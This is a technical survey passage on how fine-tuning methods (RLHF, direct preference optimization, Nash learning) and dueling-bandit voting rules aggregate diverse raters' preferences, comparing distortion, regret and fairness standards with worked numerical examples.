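Reinforcement learning from human feedback does worse. With no limit on how far the model may move, it chooses the answer with the highest Borda score. Gölz and colleagues need to apply the inequality above twice to bound its distortion, which gives an upper bound of $\kappa^2$. They also construct populations that give a lower bound. Direct preference optimization is equivalent in their model, so the same bounds apply to it.

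| $\beta$ | Chance of picking a worthless answer over a perfect one | Distortion of Nash learning | Distortion of standard preference fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.12 to 1.17 |
| 2 | 12% | 1.31 | 1.45 to 1.72 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 2.53 | 3.48 to 6.42 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.00 | 8.03 to 25.0 |

Gölz and colleagues consider a rater with a 1 per cent chance of picking the worst answer over the best, which implies a $\beta$ of about 4.6 and a distortion of 2.34 for Nash learning. They call this distortion quite reasonable for a worst case, but it still allows a system to lose up to 57 per cent of the achievable average utility.

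Distortion is lowest when users choose almost at random, because a small $\beta$ keeps all the choices on the nearly straight part of the curve, where win rates track average utilities closely. But each choice then carries little information, so the system needs far more of them. In the bounds for a limited number of users, the sampling error shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt{n}$ but grows in proportion to $1/\beta$.

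### When the model must stay near its starting point

In practice, fine-tuning includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model, called the reference model. Gölz and colleagues represent this penalty as a fixed limit on drift, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, and compare the system with the best policy within that limit.

Nash learning keeps its guarantee here, because its policy still ties with or beats every permitted alternative. For standard preference fine-tuning, the distortion can grow exponentially in $\beta$. A version of their example at $\beta = 5$ has three answers:

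- 97.5 per cent of users value C at 1, A at 0.2 and B at 0.
- The other 2.5 per cent value B at 1 and the other two at 0.

C is clearly best, but suppose the reference model almost never produces it and the limit on drift is too tight to change that. The model can still move freely between A and B. A's average utility is 0.195 and B's is 0.025, so the model should move to A.

Now suppose that nearly all the comparisons involve C, with A and B each making up 0.2 per cent of the answers that raters see. Both usually lose to C, but B wins 3.1 per cent of the time, because a few raters like it very much, and A wins 3.0 per cent. The reward model scores B slightly higher, so fine-tuning moves the model to B. The highest possible average utility is 7.8 times what B gives. In Gölz and colleagues' version, the ratio at $\beta = 10$ is about 220, compared with the 5.00 that Nash learning guarantees.

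In a direct comparison, 71 per cent of users would pick A over B, and Nash learning would use this preference. But it needs data on that comparison, and only one in every 125,000 comparisons is between A and B, so collecting 100 of them would take about 12.5 million comparisons in total. Gölz and colleagues' guarantee for a limited number of users reflects this, because its error term grows as the rarest answer appears less often in the comparisons.

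The example assumes that the two answers in each pair are drawn independently. Without that assumption, the distortion of reinforcement learning from human feedback has no upper limit at any $\beta$. Gölz and colleagues raise this as a concern about Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to users' choices between two anonymous answers. The leaderboard shows new and highly ranked models more often than others. Under some ways of choosing pairs, the top-ranked model could be far less useful to the average user than a lower-ranked one.

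The comparator also depends on how developers set the drift limit. Gölz and colleagues considered comparing each method only with policies that drift no further from the reference model than its own output does. They rejected this as a general definition because a method that never changed the reference model would then have a perfect distortion of 1. But developers usually use a penalty instead of a fixed limit, and in that case the guarantee for Nash learning compares it only with such policies. A heavy penalty then makes the comparator easier to match.

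### A defence of standard fine-tuning

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) argues that reinforcement learning from human feedback is a decent method by utilitarian standards. Haghtalab is an author of both papers. The later one doesn't overturn the earlier theorem, but traces the exponential loss to a mismatch between the answers raters compare and the answers the reference model tends to give.

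Oko and colleagues keep the Bradley–Terry model and the diverse users but make two changes. They clip the learned rewards so that no answer can have an extreme score. They also assume that the mismatch between the preference data and the reference model is at most $B$, measured as the logarithm of how many times likelier an answer is in the data than under the model. In what they call a representative regime for the strength of the penalty, the distortion is of order $\beta B$, up to logarithmic factors. If the reference model supplies the answers being compared, there is no mismatch and the distortion is of order $\beta$, which is the best possible up to a constant.

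The two results are consistent because the exponential example requires an enormous mismatch. In the proof by Gölz and colleagues, the reference model's probability of giving the popular answer must be below $e^{-2e^{\beta}}$, which is less than one in $10^{128}$ at $\beta = 5$. The logarithm of the mismatch is then nearly 300. Because this logarithm grows exponentially with $\beta$, a distortion of order $\beta B$ does too.

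A plain-language summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* describes the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. But a fairly large $B$ may be common for long answers, because probabilities multiply from word to word. If each word of a 500-word answer is 10 per cent more likely in the preference data than under the reference model, the logarithm of the ratio for the whole answer is about 48. At $\beta = 5$, $\beta B$ is then about 240, and a guarantee of that size is of little use. The bound is for the worst case, so typical losses may be far smaller.

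Developers can avoid the problem by having the reference model write the answers that raters compare. This is easy in a single round of training but harder over many. In Hao and Duan's 2024 scheme, the latest model writes each new set of answers while the reference model stays the same, so the mismatch between the two models can grow as training continues.

Even a perfect match leaves some distortion. Gölz and colleagues had left this case open. They knew only that when $\beta$ is large, standard fine-tuning has a distortion of at least about $\beta$, twice that of Nash learning. That factor of two is compatible with a result that is optimal "up to a constant". The example of two populations with identical votes doesn't depend on a mismatch, so the argument for linear regret still applies.

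### What a second question reveals

The lower limit on distortion comes from the data, so better data can remove it. In the earlier example, 19.9 per cent of users are enthusiasts for the special answer. If each user compares it with two different ordinary answers, enthusiasts nearly always choose it both times. If a user's two choices are also independent given their utilities, the special answer wins both comparisons for 31 per cent of users, compared with 25 per cent for an ordinary answer. Every win rate is still one half, but a system that records which user made each choice can now find the special answer.

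Most aggregation rules would not use this evidence. Gölz and colleagues show that, however many comparisons each user makes, the limit $\kappa$ still applies to any rule that gives an answer which loses every majority vote a probability of at most $1/m$, where $m$ is the number of answers. Both Nash learning and the Borda rule satisfy this condition. If the ordinary answers are made very slightly more valuable to the majority, the special answer narrowly loses every vote but still has by far the highest average utility. A developer who wants to match this comparator has to be willing to choose the special answer anyway.

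Halpern and colleagues describe several ways to learn more from each rater. In models where utility depends on known features of an answer, two comparisons per rater can be enough to identify the whole mix of preferences in the population. Asking raters to pick the best of three answers has a similar effect in another model. Response times can also help, since they may indicate how strongly a rater prefers one answer to another. All these results rely on extra assumptions about how people choose.

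Using such data is also difficult. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) finds that even a little information about the raters improves the results of direct preference optimization and similar methods. With full feedback from every type of user, a method can eventually learn the best policy, but no training objective of this kind both leads to that policy and uses the data efficiently.

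### Can anyone compare utilities between people?

An old objection to averaging utilities is that different people's utilities have no common unit. A person's choices can show that they prefer A to B, and perhaps that this preference is stronger than their preference for C over D, but not that it is stronger than another person's preference for B over A.

The Bradley–Terry model avoids this by giving everyone the same $\beta$, so that consistent choices count as strong preferences. Suppose one user picks A over B 90 per cent of the time and another picks B over A 75 per cent of the time. With $\beta = 5$ for both, the first user gains 0.44 from A and the second gains 0.22 from B, so A has the higher average. But the second user may read quickly and make more mistakes. If that user's $\beta$ is really 2, the same choices imply a gain of 0.55 from B, and B has the higher average.

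Rescaling everyone's utilities to a common range doesn't settle which policy the system should have matched either, because the answer can depend on the convention chosen. Gölz and colleagues require only that utilities lie between 0 and 1, so a user who cares little about the answers can value them all near zero. Other work on distortion often makes each person's utilities add up to 1 or span the full range from 0 to 1. In population 1, spanning the full range would raise the majority's value for B from 0.1 to 1. The average utility would then be 0.801 for B and 0.199 for A, so B would replace A as the policy with the highest average.

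The usual reply is that refusing to compare people also causes problems. Without any comparison, one answer counts as better than another only when some people prefer it and nobody objects, which rarely happens when raters disagree. Majority voting doesn't avoid the issue, because it gives a mild preference and a desperate one the same weight. People also make rough comparisons all the time, often with good reason, as when they judge that the right drug dose matters more to the patient about to take it than comma placement matters to an editor.

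For some tasks, developers can use a unit that means the same thing to everyone, such as minutes saved or problems solved. Money is less suitable, because how much people will pay depends on how much they have. Regret averages differences in utility, so it requires a common unit but not a common zero, whereas distortion is a ratio and requires both.

When utility has no natural unit, developers can check how wrong the scale would have to be to change which policy is best. In population 1, A remains the best answer unless the scale overstates the enthusiasts' utilities relative to everyone else's by a factor of at least about 2.5. A developer who is confident that the error is smaller than that can use the comparator without knowing exactly how different people's utilities compare.

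## The winner of pairwise majority votes

Majority votes can be counted without a common scale for utilities. A developer who distrusts every such scale can look for an answer, or a lottery over answers, that wins these votes, and measure regret in votes.

The main argument for this comparator is that if a policy wins or ties every vote, there is no alternative that most raters would prefer. The policy with the highest average utility, by contrast, can lose a majority vote to every alternative.

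### Learning from duels

Researchers call this problem dueling bandits. In each round, the system shows a rater two answers, $x_t$ and $y_t$, and observes only which one the rater prefers. It can also show the same answer twice, which gives no information but is the right choice once the system has identified the best answer.

The approach grew out of work on search engines. *Duelling Bandits with Weak Regret in Adversarial Environments* (Hilgendorf, 2018) describes an experiment in which no absolute measure of usage reliably predicted a ranking's quality, but comparisons between two rankings gave more consistent results.

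Let $p(a,b)$ be the share of raters who prefer $a$ to $b$, with $p(a,a) = \frac12$, and let $K$ be the number of answers. There are four common comparators.

- **Condorcet winner.** If an answer $a^*$ beats every other, regret is the average share of votes it would win against the two answers shown, minus one half:
$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\frac{p(a^*,x_t)+p(a^*,y_t)}{2}-\frac12\right].$$
- **Copeland winner.** Let $c(a)$ be the share of the other answers that $a$ beats. A Copeland winner $a^C$ has the highest such share, and regret is
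$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[c(a^C)-\frac{c(x_t)+c(y_t)}{2}\right].$$
- **Borda winner.** The formula is the same, with the Borda score $b(a)$, the average of $p(a,j)$ over the other answers $j$, in place of $c(a)$.
- **Von Neumann winner.** Regret is measured against whichever single challenger would have done best over the whole run:
$$\max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\frac{p(a,x_t)+p(a,y_t)}{2}-\frac12\right].$$

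Some papers add the losses of the two answers instead of averaging them, which doubles the regret. If votes change over time, $p$ also needs a subscript $t$.

### A three-way cycle

Suppose 100 raters rank three answers as follows.

| Number of raters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 34 | A, B, C |
| 33 | B, C, A |
| 33 | C, A, B |

A beats B by 67 to 33, B beats C by 67 to 33, and C beats A by 66 to 34. Every rater is consistent, but the majorities form a cycle, so there is no Condorcet winner. Each answer beats exactly one other, so all three are Copeland winners and no system can have any Copeland regret. The Borda scores are 0.505 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.495 for C.

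A system that always answers A therefore has zero regret by the Copeland and Borda standards, although 66 of the 100 raters prefer C to A. By the von Neumann standard, its regret is 0.16 per round.

The von Neumann lottery must tie with every answer. Against the lottery, A gains a net 34 per cent of the votes when the lottery draws B and loses a net 32 per cent when it draws C, so the probabilities of B and C are in the ratio 32 to 34. B loses to A by the same margin as it beats C, so A and C are equally likely. The lottery is therefore 0.34 for A, 0.32 for B and 0.34 for C.

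Such a lottery always exists. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) proves this with a game in which two players each choose a lottery and a rater votes between the answers drawn. The rules treat both players alike, so neither has an advantage. Von Neumann's minimax theorem then guarantees that some lottery wins at least half the votes on average, whatever the opponent does. If there is a Condorcet winner, the only such lottery gives it a probability of 1.

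The guarantee holds only before the draw. In the cycle, whichever answer is drawn, about two thirds of the raters would prefer some other answer. But they can't agree in advance on a single answer that would beat the lottery.

The regret formula doesn't require a lottery when votes are fixed. A system that answered A in 34 of every 100 rounds, B in 32 and C in 34 would have no regret either, because the formula compares it with one challenger for the whole run.

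### Two learners playing each other

A system can approach the von Neumann winner without estimating the table of votes. Dudík and colleagues do this by running two copies of an algorithm related to Hedge against each other, with one choosing $x_t$ and the other choosing $y_t$. The copy whose answer wins the rater's vote scores $+1$, and the other scores $-1$.

Let $o_t$ be the first copy's score. Each copy is no-regret on its own, so it does almost as well as if it had stuck with any fixed answer $a$. If $E$ is the most it can fall short, then

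$$\sum_t o_t \ge \sum_t \big[2p(a,y_t)-1\big] - E, \qquad -\sum_t o_t \ge \sum_t \big[2p(a,x_t)-1\big] - E.$$

When we add these inequalities, the scores cancel, and dividing by four gives

$$\sum_t\left[\frac{p(a,x_t)+p(a,y_t)}{2}-\frac12\right]\le \frac{E}{2}.$$

This is true of every challenger $a$, so the von Neumann regret is at most $E/2$. With high probability, $E$ is of order $\sqrt{KT\log K}$, and the bound holds even if an opponent changes the votes from round to round.

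Dudík and colleagues also let the challengers be whole policies, which can answer each prompt differently. Regret then grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of policies, but the two copies must keep a weight for every policy, which is impossible for anything like a language model. Their more practical algorithms avoid this by relying on an ordinary classifier, but their regret is higher, growing like $T^{2/3}$.

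### What copies do to the result

Dudík and colleagues' main argument for the von Neumann winner concerns duplicates. Suppose someone adds A′, an exact copy of A, to the cycle. C beats both A and A′, so it has two wins, while A, A′ and B have one each. This breaks the three-way tie and makes C the only Copeland winner. C also becomes the Borda winner, with a score of 0.55 against 0.503 for A.

| Answer copied | Copeland winner | Borda winner | Von Neumann lottery |
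|---|---|---|---|
| None | A, B and C tie | A | A 0.34, B 0.32, C 0.34 |
| A | C | C | A and its copy share 0.34; the rest is unchanged |
| B | A | A | B and its copy share 0.32; the rest is unchanged |
| C | B | B | C and its copy share 0.34; the rest is unchanged |

Whoever writes the list of candidates can thus make any of the three answers win by copying the one that answer beats. The von Neumann lottery needs no change except to divide the copied answer's probability among its copies, and it still wins or ties every vote.

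This matters for language models because they produce many versions of the same answer. If a model phrases one piece of advice in twenty ways and another in two, the pool of candidates reflects the model's tendencies as well as the raters' opinions. Developers can remove exact duplicates, but paraphrases are harder to handle. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction to reward learning that weights each answer by how much of the space of possible answers lies closest to it, so answers with many close neighbors count for less. Applying the correction requires choosing how to measure closeness.

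Halpern and colleagues note that adding a paraphrase can also change the von Neumann winner, however close the paraphrase is to the original. Suppose 100 raters split evenly between A and B, so that any lottery over the two is a von Neumann winner. A slightly better wording of A might beat A and also win over one of B's supporters. It would then beat B by 51 to 49, and the von Neumann winner would put all its probability on the new wording.

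### How often do the winners differ?

In *Copeland Dueling Bandits*, Zoghi, Karnin and colleagues (2015) checked how often different kinds of winner overlap. The von Neumann winner is a lottery over options, so they counted an overlap if the other winner had any chance of being drawn.

| Pair of winners | Share of cases in which they overlap |
|---|---|
| Copeland and von Neumann | 99.94% |
| Borda and von Neumann | 77.66% |
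| Copeland and Borda | 51.49% |

The figures come from web search, not language models. Zoghi and colleagues took 136 simple ways of ranking web pages, each based on a single feature such as PageRank, and compared every pair 400,000 times. They simulated the clicks that decided each comparison, using a model of someone who reads widely on a topic. They then drew smaller sets of rankers from the 136. Under the other two standard click models, one ranker beats all the others, so whether these data contain cycles depends on the simulated user.

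Some of the agreement is also automatic, because the Copeland and von Neumann winners are the same whenever a Condorcet winner exists. A lottery over several answers also has more chances to overlap with another rule's choice, though Dudík and colleagues found that most lotteries in similar data contained one or three answers and none contained more than five.

The low overlap between Copeland and Borda is more informative, because both are reasonable ways to count the same votes, and in about half of these cases a developer's choice between them would have changed the winner.

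The von Neumann winner can differ from both the Copeland winner and the Borda winner. In an example by Dudík and colleagues, option D beats three of its four rivals and has the highest Borda score, but it loses to A by 75 to 25. The von Neumann lottery picks A, B or C with equal probability and never picks D. An option drawn from this lottery beats D 51.7 per cent of the time.

### Votes that change over time

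Raters' tastes and the mix of raters can both shift. Saha, Koren and Mansour (2020) argue in *Adversarial Dueling Bandits* that a Condorcet comparator makes little sense if preferences can change arbitrarily, because it assumes that the same answer wins in every round.

The Copeland winner has a different problem. Suppose regret uses the votes from the whole run to decide which answers beat which. Hilgendorf shows that a single vote can then matter enormously. Let A and B be the two leading answers, with equal records against everyone else, and let their votes against each other be exactly even until the last round. A coin toss decides the last vote. The winner's Copeland score is now higher by $1/(K-1)$, and regret applies this difference to every round since the start. Whatever the system did, it had only an even chance of favouring the right answer, so its expected regret is at least

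$$\frac{T}{2(K-1)}.$$

With ten answers and 10,000 rounds, that is a regret of 556 from one vote, and no algorithm can avoid it. Under the Borda or von Neumann standard, the same vote would change total regret by less than one.

A developer could instead compute a Copeland score separately in each round. But Hilgendorf shows that if each round has only one vote per pair, this score is equivalent to the Borda score.

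Borda regret can grow more slowly than linearly, but learning is still slow. Saha and colleagues prove that the best possible rate against changing preferences is of order $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors. Learning is slow because the system may have to show answers it already knows are bad. Suppose A and B tie, but A beats C by 90 to 10 and B beats C by only 80 to 20. A has the higher Borda score, but the system can only find this out by continuing to show C. *Borda Regret Minimization for Generalized Linear Dueling Bandits* proves a lower bound that also grows like $T^{2/3}$ for preferences that never change, so the slow rate isn't caused by changing preferences.

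The formulas above are appropriate if users see both answers. If a paid rater compares the answers and users see only one, a developer may prefer weak regret, which counts only the better of the two. Hilgendorf's algorithm uses this by choosing one answer carefully and its opponent at random. Its weak Borda regret is at most $\frac{K-1}{K}\sqrt{KT\ln K}$. For ten answers, this guarantees regret of at most 0.01 per round after about 187,000 rounds, whereas Saha and colleagues' bound for ordinary Borda regret guarantees the same level only after about 5 billion.

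| Comparator | Fixed votes | Votes that can change arbitrarily |
|---|---|---|
| Condorcet winner | Order $\log T$, if one exists | Hardly applicable |
| Copeland winner | Order $\log T$, if no vote is tied | Linear in the worst case |
| Borda winner | Order $\log T$ with a clear lead; $T^{2/3}$ in the worst case | Order $T^{2/3}$ |
| Von Neumann winner | Order $\sqrt{T}$ or better | Order $\sqrt{T}$ |

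The logarithms in this table can be misleading because the constants multiplying them grow as votes get closer. Komiyama, Honda and Nakagawa (2016), in *Copeland Dueling Bandit Problem*, calculated these constants for sets of 16 rankers from the same search data. The constant for one of Zoghi and colleagues' algorithms averaged about 880,000, while the best achievable constant was about 670. With the larger constant, the logarithmic term after a million rounds is about 12 million, which is more than the largest possible regret.

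Assuming that a Condorcet winner exists makes learning easier but is risky. In an example by Komiyama and colleagues, one answer narrowly beats three others, which beat each other in a cycle by 90 to 10. A system that assumes a Condorcet winner can quickly rule out the three, since each clearly loses to another, and pick the fourth by elimination. This reasoning fails when there is no Condorcet winner. Zoghi and colleagues ran an algorithm that makes this assumption on such a case, and its regret grew linearly.

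### Reward models count Borda scores

Standard preference fine-tuning already uses one of these voting rules implicitly. Halpern and colleagues prove that the usual reward model ranks answers by their Borda scores, assuming unlimited data and a reward for each answer that can take any value.

Take one prompt, and draw pairs of answers independently from some pool. Bradley–Terry training chooses the rewards $r$ that minimize

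$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{y,z}\big[\,p(y,z)\,\ln \sigma(r(y)-r(z))\,\big], \qquad \sigma(s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}.$$

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each reward is zero, which means that

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(z))\big] = \mathbb{E}_z\big[p(y,z)\big] \quad\text{for every answer } y.$$

The right side is the Borda score of $y$ against the pool. The left side is the same increasing function of $r(y)$ for every answer, so one answer has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

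When the three answers in the cycle are equally common, the fitted rewards are about 0.013 for A, 0 for B and −0.013 for C. These rewards are almost equal, but if fine-tuning maximizes reward without a penalty for drift, the fine-tuned model will always answer A, which loses to C by 66 to 34.

Many developers take a majority vote on each pair before training and treat the minority's choices as noise. This changes the voting rule. Each $p(y,z)$ becomes 1 or 0, so the Borda score becomes the share of opponents that an answer beats, which is its Copeland score. In the earlier example with camps of 51 and 49, this step alone would change the reward model's top answer from B to A. (An answer that wins every vote would get an infinite reward, so training needs some limit on the size of rewards.)

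Real reward models share parameters between answers, so their rankings can differ from the result of a vote. Halpern and colleagues report that when rewards are a weighted sum of an answer's features, the fitted model can rank one answer below another even if every rater prefers it, which can't happen with unrestricted rewards. The ranking can be wrong because the weights that best fit all the other comparisons can favour the worse answer.

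### How Nash learning works

Nash learning from human feedback aims for the von Neumann winner directly. As *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) sets it out, developers first fit a preference model, which takes a prompt and two answers and predicts the probability that a rater prefers the first. Unlike a reward model, it can represent cycles, since it doesn't have to put every answer on one scale. They then look for a policy that does as well as possible against its toughest opponent:

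$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi'),$$

where $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the chance that a rater prefers an answer from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. For a single prompt with a fixed list of answers, the solution is the von Neumann lottery. With a language model, developers approximate it by self-play, training the model to beat answers from its own earlier versions.

In practice they also penalize drift from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Each player pays $\tau$ times its own divergence from the reference. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that this game has exactly one equilibrium. At the equilibrium, each answer's probability satisfies

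$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{P(y \succ \pi^*)/\tau}.$$

Standard fine-tuning has the same form, with the reward $r(y)$ in place of $P(y \succ \pi^*)$. But a reward model scores an answer by how it does against the pool of answers in the data, many of which the trained model may never give, while Nash learning scores it against the model's current answers. If the model shifts towards A in the three-way cycle, C's score rises because C beats A, and this pulls the model back towards the lottery.

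*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* reports a text summarization experiment in which a model trained by Nash learning won 59.8 per cent of comparisons against one trained the usual way. Nash learning aims specifically to win comparisons, so the result is good evidence that the method works, but it doesn't show that votes are the right standard.

### Regret when preferences can be cyclic

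In 2026, Lee, Hong and colleagues, in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, studied how fast a system can learn this kind of equilibrium. Write $P_\tau$ for the chance of winning after subtracting a policy's own penalty and adding its opponent's. Their regret is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\frac12 - \min_{\pi'} P_\tau(\pi_t \succ \pi')\Big].$$

This standard is stricter than Dudík and colleagues' because the challenger can change every round. The system that works through A, B and C in fixed proportions has no regret against any single challenger. But some answer always beats the one it is giving, so with no penalty for drift, it loses about 0.167 per round by this measure. To do well, a system has to use the lottery in each round.

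Lee and colleagues assume that each answer has $d$ known features and that an unknown $d \times d$ table of numbers determines how any two answers fare against each other. The table allows cycles. In each round, their simpler algorithm computes the equilibrium for its current estimate of the table and plays it, without deliberately exploring.

Their main result is that a policy's shortfall is at most proportional to the square of the estimation error. The penalty makes the best policy change smoothly as the estimates change, and a small mistake near a smooth optimum costs very little, much as a step away from the top of a rounded hill loses hardly any height. Estimation errors typically shrink like $1/\sqrt{t}$. If the shortfall were proportional to the error, it would add up to about 2,000 over a million rounds, times a constant. The squares add up to only about 14. Ignoring smaller factors,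 the regret is of order

$$\frac{d^4(\log T)^2}{\tau} \quad\text{or}\quad d^2\sqrt{T}, \quad\text{whichever is smaller.}$$

Earlier proofs of such fast rates needed one particular penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Lee and colleagues show that any strongly convex penalty will do.

The bounds are less encouraging for language models, which can have thousands of features. With $d = 1{,}000$, $d^4$ is a trillion, and even $d^2\sqrt{T}$ is larger than $T$ until $T$ reaches about a trillion rounds. A second algorithm explores first, then commits to one policy. Its bounds don't grow directly with $d$, but they rise faster with time, like $\sqrt{T}$ at best. Both algorithms also need the available answers to vary enough in their features to reveal the whole table.

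The comparator also depends on the penalty. A large $\tau$ makes learning fast partly because it keeps the target close to the reference model, which leaves less to learn.

### Can 51 per cent win everything?

One objection to these benchmarks is that they can let a bare majority decide the outcome entirely. If 51 raters prefer A and 49 prefer B, A is the Condorcet, Copeland and von Neumann winner, and a system must always choose A to have no regret. The von Neumann lottery doesn't prevent this, because it splits probability between options only when majorities form a cycle.

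Even then, the shares needn't match the support for each answer. Suppose the three groups in the cycle had 45, 30 and 25 members instead of 34, 33 and 33. The lottery would be 0.5 for A, 0.1 for B and 0.4 for C, although more people rank B first than rank C first. This happens because an answer's probability depends on the margin between the other two.

A defender of majority rule can reply that someone has to lose. Giving B would overrule 51 people in favour of 49, and without utilities there is no evidence that the 49 care more. The reply is stronger when people are in the minority on some prompts and the majority on others. If the same 49 lose every time, it is hard to see why they should accept majority rule.

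The Borda score can pick a different winner because it favours what most people find acceptable over what a narrow majority likes best. Critics say this rewards bland answers. It also works only if the pool includes other answers that show how acceptable each one is. With just A and B, the Borda winner is the majority's choice. In the earlier example, B scores higher than A only if C, which nobody ranks first, makes up more than 2 per cent of the answers that raters compare. A developer could therefore change the winner by changing the pool, even if every rater's preferences stayed the same.

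The penalty in Nash learning keeps a narrow majority from getting its answer every time. If the reference model gives two answers equally often, the equilibrium odds of A are $e^{(q-1/2)/\tau}$, where $q$ is the share of raters who prefer A. At $\tau = 0.1$, a 51 per cent majority gets its answer 52.5 per cent of the time, a 60 per cent majority 73 per cent, and a 90 per cent majority 98 per cent. Whether this compromise looks fair depends on the reference model. If that model gave B only 1 per cent of the time, a 49 per cent minority who prefer B would get it about 0.9 per cent of the time.

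Finally, a developer can accept a little regret. Suppose the system gives each answer as often as raters prefer it, so A 51 per cent of the time and B 49 per cent. Its von Neumann regret is

$$(q-\tfrac12)(1-q) = 0.01 \times 0.49 = 0.0049$$

per round. This is linear, so the system isn't no-regret, but the loss is tiny because the vote was so close. The same policy with a 90 per cent majority would lose 0.04 per round. Copeland regret makes no such distinction. It would charge the system 0.49 per round for sharing with a minority of 49 per cent, since it counts only who won. A developer who wants to leave room for large minorities could therefore use the von Neumann standard and set a small allowance per round, instead of requiring average regret to reach zero.

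## The worst-off group and each rater's own best outcome

Majority votes and average utility can both leave a minority with nothing. *Fair Algorithms for Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits* (Hossain, Micha and Shah, 2020) gives an example with ten people and two options. Four people get a utility of 1 from the first option and 0 from the second, and the other six get the reverse. The second option wins the vote by 6 to 4 and has the higher average utility. A system with no regret by either standard therefore gives the four people nothing in every round.

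Other comparators treat each group or person separately, so a majority's gains can't offset a minority's losses just because the majority is larger. The main argument for these comparators is that people have little reason to accept a system that ignores them in every round because they are outnumbered.

### Three standards that can disagree

Suppose the raters fall into $K$ groups. Let $U_k(\pi)$ be the average utility of policy $\pi$ to group $k$, and let $\pi_k^*$ be the policy that is best for that group alone.

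- **Max-min** chooses the policy with the highest minimum, $\max_\pi \min_k U_k(\pi)$.
- **Minimax regret** keeps every group as close as possible to its own best policy, $\min_\pi \max_k\,[U_k(\pi_k^*) - U_k(\pi)]$.
- **Nash welfare**, named after the mathematician John Nash, is the product of the utilities, $\prod_k U_k(\pi)$. It is zero if any group gets nothing.

Max-min and minimax regret can select different answers, for example, when group 1 values answer X at 0.3 and answer Y at 0.2, and group 2 values X at 0.4 and Y at 0.9.

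| Policy | Group 1 | Group 2 | Lowest utility | Largest regret | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always X | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Always Y | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| X one time in six | 0.217 | 0.817 | 0.217 | 0.083 | 0.177 |

Max-min picks X, because group 1 is worse off under either answer and X is better for it. Group 1 gains 0.1 and group 2 loses 0.5. If the system has to give a single answer, minimax regret picks Y, which leaves group 1 only 0.1 short of its best. If the system can instead use a lottery that picks X with probability $p$, group 1's regret is $0.1(1-p)$ and group 2's is $0.5p$. These are equal at $p = 1/6$, which lowers the largest regret from 0.1 to about 0.083. Nash welfare picks Y every time.

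If every group's regret is at most $\varepsilon$, meaning its utility is within $\varepsilon$ of its own best, then the worst-off group's utility is within $\varepsilon$ of the max-min value, because no policy can give a group more than its best. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) proves a version of this for a single model that adapts to stated preferences, and notes that the converse is false. In the example, always answering X is optimal by the max-min standard but leaves group 2 with the largest possible regret.

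A planner can also compromise between minimizing average regret and minimizing the largest regret. *Leave No One Undermined* (2025) studies a planner who dislikes unequal regret across subgroups, for example one who minimizes average squared regret. If the two groups are the same size, a planner who minimizes average squared regret would give X about 4 per cent of the time, while one who minimizes average regret would never give it.

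To turn max-min into a regret measure, a developer adds up the shortfall in each round:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\max_\pi \min_k U_k(\pi) - \min_k U_k(\pi_t)\Big].$$

Regret depends on whether the developer takes the minimum across groups before or after summing over rounds. Suppose two groups prefer different answers, and each gets a utility of 1 from its own answer and 0 from the other. A system that alternates between the answers gives one group nothing in every round, while a coin toss gives each group an expected utility of 0.5. Taking the minimum in each round therefore gives alternating a regret of 0.5 per round relative to the coin toss. If the developer instead adds up each group's utility over the whole run and then takes the minimum, alternating has no regret.

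### Which comparisons between groups does each standard need?

All three standards compare utilities across groups, but they require the scale to have different properties, as changing the units or zero point of one group's scale shows.

| Change to the X/Y example | Max-min | Minimax regret | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | X | X at 1/6 | Y |
| Halve group 2's utilities | X at 5/7 | X at 2/7 | Y |
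| Add 0.3 to group 1's utilities | X at 2/3 | X at 1/6 | Y |
| Subtract 0.2 from group 1's utilities | X | X at 1/6 | X at 9/10 |

Nash welfare doesn't need a common unit, because halving one group's utilities halves the product for every policy and so doesn't change their ranking. But it depends heavily on what counts as zero. Minimax regret needs a common unit but no common zero, and max-min needs both.

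Max-min depends on identifying the worst-off group, but comparisons can't show which group that is because they reveal only differences in utility. *Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) addresses this by assuming that every reward function has the same known average under some base policy. Max-min then maximizes the smallest gain any group gets relative to that base. If the base policy in the X/Y example chooses each answer half the time, any change hurts one of the groups, so max-min would keep the base policy.

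### Training for the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) brought the max-min standard to language models. It starts with each group's regret, which it calls the "alignment gap". This is the difference between the reward a group would get from its own best policy and the reward it gets from the trained model. The paper proves a lower bound on the gap when developers fit one reward model to everyone. The bound is higher for groups that have more distinctive preferences or make up a smaller share of the raters.

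The method has two stages. The first sorts raters into a fixed number of clusters by alternately assigning each rater to the reward model that best explains their choices and refitting each model to the raters assigned to it. The second repeatedly finds the cluster with the lowest expected reward under the current policy and adjusts the language model to raise that reward.

In a small test with GPT-2, 80 per cent of the simulated raters wanted positive film reviews and 20 per cent wanted short ones. A single reward model led to positive but long-winded reviews, while max-min training produced reviews that were both positive and short. The two goals hardly conflict, though, so the test doesn't show what happens when one group can gain only if the other loses.

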